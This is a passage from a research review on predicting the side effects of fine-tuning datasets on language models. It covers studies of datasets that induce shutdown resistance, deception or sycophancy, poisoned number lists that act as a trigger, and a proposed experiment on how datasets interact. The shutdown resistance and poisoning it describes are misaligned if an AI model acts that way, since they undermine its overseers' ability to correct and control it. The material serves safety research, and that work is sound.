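The simplest method is to read the dataset and guess. Ye and colleagues tested this on datasets from their collection of 6,575. Each dataset looks like ordinary training data but causes one of eight side effects, such as resisting shutdown or approving of drunk driving. In a small study, 21 machine-learning researchers read eight datasets each and chose the side effect they expected from the list of eight. In 63% of trials they named one that the dataset causes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 86%, and random guessing would have succeeded in 50%.

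Guessing does so well because most of the datasets cause several of the behaviours. If only the intended behaviour counts as correct, the researchers score 21%, GPT-5.6 Sol 57% and random guessing 12.5%. When any behaviour the dataset causes counts, always predicting shutdown resistance would have beaten the researchers, because about 67% of the datasets in the study caused it. GPT-5.6 Sol made that prediction in 64 of the 82 trials where it missed the intended behaviour. Its 57% score is therefore more informative than its 86%, and is still far above chance.

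The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much worse on a harder question. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked whether training a model on a particular dataset would clearly increase a particular failure, such as deception or sycophancy, as measured by multiple-choice questions. On a balanced set of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time, no better than a coin toss. The failure appeared in only about 22% of the original test cases, whereas every dataset in Ye and colleagues' study caused at least one behaviour on the list.

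Chen and colleagues also report AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case with the failure than to one without it. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Models that forecast the results of their own training scored 0.45.

Splitting up the task raised the score to 0.80. A language model rates how coherently the dataset pushes towards the particular failure and how broadly it pushes towards misbehaviour. A logistic regression then combines these ratings with how often this failure has appeared after other training runs and how often the model being trained already shows it. The resulting probabilities had a mean squared error of 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for always forecasting 22%, so the forecasts are useful but far from precise.

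### Forecasts from a model's internals

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, let the base model read the training examples and average its internal activity over them. They then add a multiple of this average to the activity while the model answers test questions. If the data carries a hidden preference, the answers should shift towards it without any training. On one GPU this took about a fifth of the time of fine-tuning. They tried it on datasets that look harmless but change a model's favourite animal, leader or place. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

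| Preference | Base model | Forecast | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are good, the third gets the direction right but misses most of the change, and the fourth gets the direction wrong. The good ones may be partly luck, because Wang and colleagues tried several multiples of the average and reported the best result. A developer making a real forecast has to choose the multiple in advance. In Wang and colleagues' tests of unsafe answers, the method forecast the highest rate for instruction data without safety topics (52.1%), but training on secure code produced the highest actual rate (47.9%).

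In 2025, Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Ye and colleagues list them among the interpretability methods that researchers have adapted to screen training data. A developer can use a persona vector to check whether a dataset pushes the model towards a trait, but needs a separate vector for each trait.

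Activation steering adds a direction of this kind to the model's activations while it generates text, without changing its weights. It also has side effects. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered about 50 behaviours one at a time in each of three models and scored 67 behaviours each time. Between a third and a half of the possible side effects were statistically significant. When two behaviours affected each other, the effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of pairs. No measure of similarity between the two directions can predict this difference in sign, because similarity is the same whichever behaviour is steered.

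Their forecast uses only ordinary text from the unsteered model. From it they learn how activity in one layer carries over to a later layer, and which activity there goes with each behaviour. For the strongest tenth of predicted effects, the forecast got the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The predicted and measured rankings of side effects correlated at only 0.27 to 0.39, although two halves of the measurements agreed at 0.79 to 0.91. Knowing how much each behaviour had moved under other steering directions worked better for finding the largest effects. That information comes from experiments, so this result gives some support to measuring effects instead of inferring them.

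### Forecasts that need some training

Some side effects can be predicted from the size of the intended effect. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic advice in one field, such as medicine, and tested them in others. They converted the rates of such advice with the probit function, which stretches the ends of the scale much as log-odds do. For each pair of fields, plotting one converted rate against the other gave points close to a single straight line, whatever the model or learning rate. For models left out of the fit, the line explained a median of 67% of the variance for unsafe advice and 94% for sycophancy.

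One exception was a pair of fields where the slope was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other models. Another was the slope for unsafe advice, which fell when only the last layers were trained. The forecast also requires the rate in the trained field after training, by which time a developer could test the other fields directly, so it is most useful for side effects that are hard to test.

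*Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also starts from a finished model. Its method, MNEME, looks for internal features that became stronger or weaker during fine-tuning and uses a language model to describe them. When hazardous knowledge had been removed from a model, the descriptions matched the affected school and university subjects with 92% to 98% accuracy. Accuracy was lower for emergent misalignment, and the paper reports it inconsistently, as 50% in the introduction and 68.2% in the results table. In that table, MNEME's accuracy equals its recall and its precision is 100%. This is only possible if the test contained no unaffected categories, so the test could not measure false alarms.

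The most accurate forecasts are of intended performance. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) combines simple statistics about a dataset with measurements from the first 100 training steps. Across 370 new runs, its predictions of scores on a general-knowledge test were typically off by 1.5 percentage points. The predictor was trained on hundreds of earlier runs with the same model, and no comparable record exists for most side effects.

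### Which forecasts can handle several updates?

Most of these studies tested one update at a time, and some of the methods can't represent an interaction at all:

| Forecast based on | What it requires | Several updates together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the data | The datasets | Possible, but without a separate estimate of the interaction |
| Average internal activity | The datasets and the base model | Averages the datasets; untested on mixtures |
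| Steering directions | The base model and ordinary text | Adds up the separate effects |
| Rate in the trained field | The trained model | Possible in principle; tested on single datasets |
| Comparison of internals | The trained model | Possible, but only after building the combination |
| Short trial run | The dataset and 100 training steps | Treats the mixture as one dataset |
| Measured interactions | Scores for single updates and pairs | Forecasts new combinations of measured updates |

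Averaging activity over the training data is a serious weakness when the data is a mixture. In the German experiment by Clarke and colleagues, 5,000 poisoned number lists had no effect until the researchers added 100,000 clean ones. Clean lists make up 95% of this mixture, so the forecast would probably be close to the forecast for clean data alone. The steering formula is also linear, so its forecast for two directions together is always the sum of the separate forecasts.

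A language model that reads both datasets could in principle notice that the clean lists lack the trigger. Chen and colleagues included mixtures in which harmful examples made up 10%, 25% or 50% of otherwise ordinary training data. But they didn't train on every combination of the ingredients, so their results don't show whether the forecaster can predict interactions.

### What an interaction model requires

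For ten updates, a pairwise model has 56 terms, compared with 1,024 for a model that includes every interaction. The developer needs at least 56 scored models to estimate the 56 terms. Building those models takes ten training runs with merging or 55 with retraining. For 24 updates, a pairwise model has 301 terms, and adding three-way interactions raises the total to 2,325.

Pairwise terms don't always improve the forecast. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on different subsets of examples about sport and music. On subsets left out of the fit, an additive model explained 58% of the variance and a pairwise model 57%. But pairwise terms helped a lot on an artificial reasoning task with 24 groups of training examples. After fitting to 1,024 of the 16.8 million possible subsets, the additive model explained 33%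 of the variance and the pairwise model 65%.

Heidari and colleagues did better in both cases with a model that adds up a few products, each with one factor per group. It explained 67% of the variance in the first experiment and 91% to 93% in the second. Such a model can include interactions of any order with few parameters, but only if the interactions fit this form.

### Sparse regression

Another way to reduce the number of measurements is to assume that most terms are zero, without knowing which ones. Sparse regression either fits all the candidate terms together with a penalty on nonzero ones, or adds terms one at a time, choosing the one that best explains the remaining error. If only a few terms matter, it can find them with fewer measurements than there are candidates. *STRIDE* (2026) uses this idea to trace a model's answers to individual training examples, and reports that most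 of the influence comes from a small fraction of them.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) applies it mainly to the words in a prompt, taking between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n measurements for n words. By the same rule, ten updates would require measuring 66 to 266 models, more than the 56 needed to fit a full pairwise model. The rule can require fewer models than a pairwise fit when there are more updates. For 100 updates, it gives about 1,300 to 5,300 models, compared with 5,051 for the full pairwise model.

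Their method also relies on large interactions having subsets with large effects. This was true of over 80% of the subsets they checked in two tasks, but nobody knows whether it holds for fine-tuning updates. A developer who tests each dataset alone and follows up only those with an effect would discard both halves of the German mixture. Testing random combinations would reveal their joint effect, because each half raises the German rate by 72 points when the other is present, and so by 36 points on average. If an effect of the same size required five datasets together, each dataset's average effect would be only 4.5 points, which is easy to miss.

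Sparse regression fails when many terms matter, and redundant datasets can cause that. Suppose that any one of three datasets is enough to teach a skill. With x = 1 for a dataset that is present and 0 for one that is absent, the skill is

1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)(1 − x₃)

Multiplying this out gives seven terms. If a task needs two such skills, with three datasets for each, the product has 49 terms, with interactions up to the sixth order. A sparse model limited to three-way interactions leaves out 22 of those terms.

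The reasoning task of Heidari and colleagues has this structure. Sparse regression with terms up to triples predicted new subsets better than the pairwise model did, leaving 27% of the variance unexplained. But its error was more than twice that of the additive model when it predicted the effect of removing all the groups that teach one required skill. A method that predicts random combinations well on average may therefore predict a particular one poorly, such as the combination used to train the model a company wants to ship.

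An interaction model cannot forecast the effect of an update that nobody has measured, or any effect on a behaviour that nobody has scored. It has no terms for a new dataset, even one similar to an old one, whereas a language model can at least read the dataset and make a forecast. Ye and colleagues retrained a small model on 540 datasets and scored 18 behaviours. Of the datasets that reproduced their intended side effect, 96% also caused at least one other, with an average of four. Researchers can score existing models on more behaviours without further training, but they have to think of those behaviours first.

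### A proposed test

One possible experiment, which is this reference's own proposal, is to train a base model on all 32 combinations of five datasets, with five random seeds for each. The combination with no datasets is the base model itself, so the other 31 require 155 training runs. Each dataset contributes the same examples wherever it appears, so adding one doesn't displace another, but combinations with more datasets train for longer. A few extra runs that repeat a single dataset would show how much the longer training matters by itself.

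One pair should have a known strong interaction, such as the poisoned and clean number lists, to check that the experiment can detect one. The experimenter should then repeat the experiment with ordinary datasets drawn at random, because datasets chosen for their interactions would make interactions look more common than they are. All models answer the same test questions, some of which contain names or formats from the training data. For each behaviour, the experimenter records both the rate and the log-odds.

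The forecasters get the scores of the base model, the five single-dataset models and the ten pairs. They then predict the other 16 combinations, which contain three or more datasets, and record their predictions before seeing the results. The forecasts differ in how many scores they use and on which scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base model gives harmful answers 2% of the time, and that A, B and C each raise this to 5%. The rate is 12% for A with C and for B with C, but 30% for A with B. The forecasts for all three together are:

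| Forecast | Scores used | Predicted rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Additive in percentage points | 4 | 11% |
| Additive in log-odds | 4 | 26% |
| Pairwise in percentage points | 7 | 41% |
| Pairwise in log-odds | 7 | 53% |

The second forecast assumes that apparent interactions come only from the scale. The straight lines that Mukherjee and colleagues found are a good reason to take it seriously. A language model that reads the datasets should make two further forecasts, one using the scores of the base and single-dataset models and one that also uses the scores of the pairs. Comparing the accuracy of these two forecasts would show whether the pairs add anything to what the model can infer without them.

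### Noise in the proposed test

Estimates of interactions are noisy. At a rate of 10%, a sample of 1,000 replies has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points. A pairwise interaction combines four such rates, so its standard error is about 1.9 points, and a third-order interaction combines eight, which gives about 2.7. Forecasts for larger combinations are worse. The pairwise forecast for all five datasets is

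(sum of the 10 pairs) − 3 × (sum of the 5 single-dataset models) + 6 × (base model)

Any error in the base model's rate is therefore multiplied by six in this forecast. If all the rates are near 10%, its standard error is about 9 points, compared with 4.3 for the additive forecast. The additive forecast could be more accurate for that reason alone, even if the interactions are real. Generating replies takes much less compute than training, so the experimenter should collect many more of them, especially from the base model.

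Differences between training runs are harder to reduce. When Ye and colleagues retrained on their 540 datasets, only 66% of the intended side effects passed the threshold again, though most of those that failed were weak. If the rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, a pairwise interaction measured from the base model with one run per combination has a standard error of 5.5 points. Sampling unlimited replies would reduce it only to 5.2, while training with five seeds per combination instead would reduce it to 2.5.

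Fitting the pairwise model to a different set of 16 models would reduce the noise much further. The experimenter can fit it to the combinations of zero, two or four datasets and predict the combinations of one, three or five. With 1,000 replies per model and no seed variation, every forecast then has a standard error of 0.95 points, because no single score has a weight above 3/8. This test is less like the problem a developer faces, since it requires training on four datasets to predict the result of training on three. But both analyses use the same 32 models, so the experimenter can report both.

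### Results that would decide the question

Pairwise forecasts would be worth the extra measurements if they clearly beat the additive forecast in log-odds on most sets of datasets, and also beat the language model that hasn't seen the pairs. The evidence would be especially convincing if they identified combinations above a limit set in advance, such as 5% harmful answers, that the other forecasts missed, without many false alarms.

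If the additive forecast in log-odds did equally well, the interaction terms would be redundant, and a developer could test the base model and the five single-dataset models without testing the pairs. If a language model could forecast equally well given only the datasets, even those tests would be unnecessary for forecasting.

All the forecasts might also fail even though repeated runs agree. If the pairwise forecasts failed on both scales, that would suggest important interactions among three or more datasets. The biological measures would still describe the landscape, but only after a developer had built the models.

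The experimenter could use the same data to test whether ruggedness predicts forecast errors. For each behaviour, they can measure ruggedness by estimating γ, the correlation between a dataset's effects in neighbouring combinations, from the first 16 models. If forecasts are no worse for behaviours with a low γ, then γ is not a useful warning sign.
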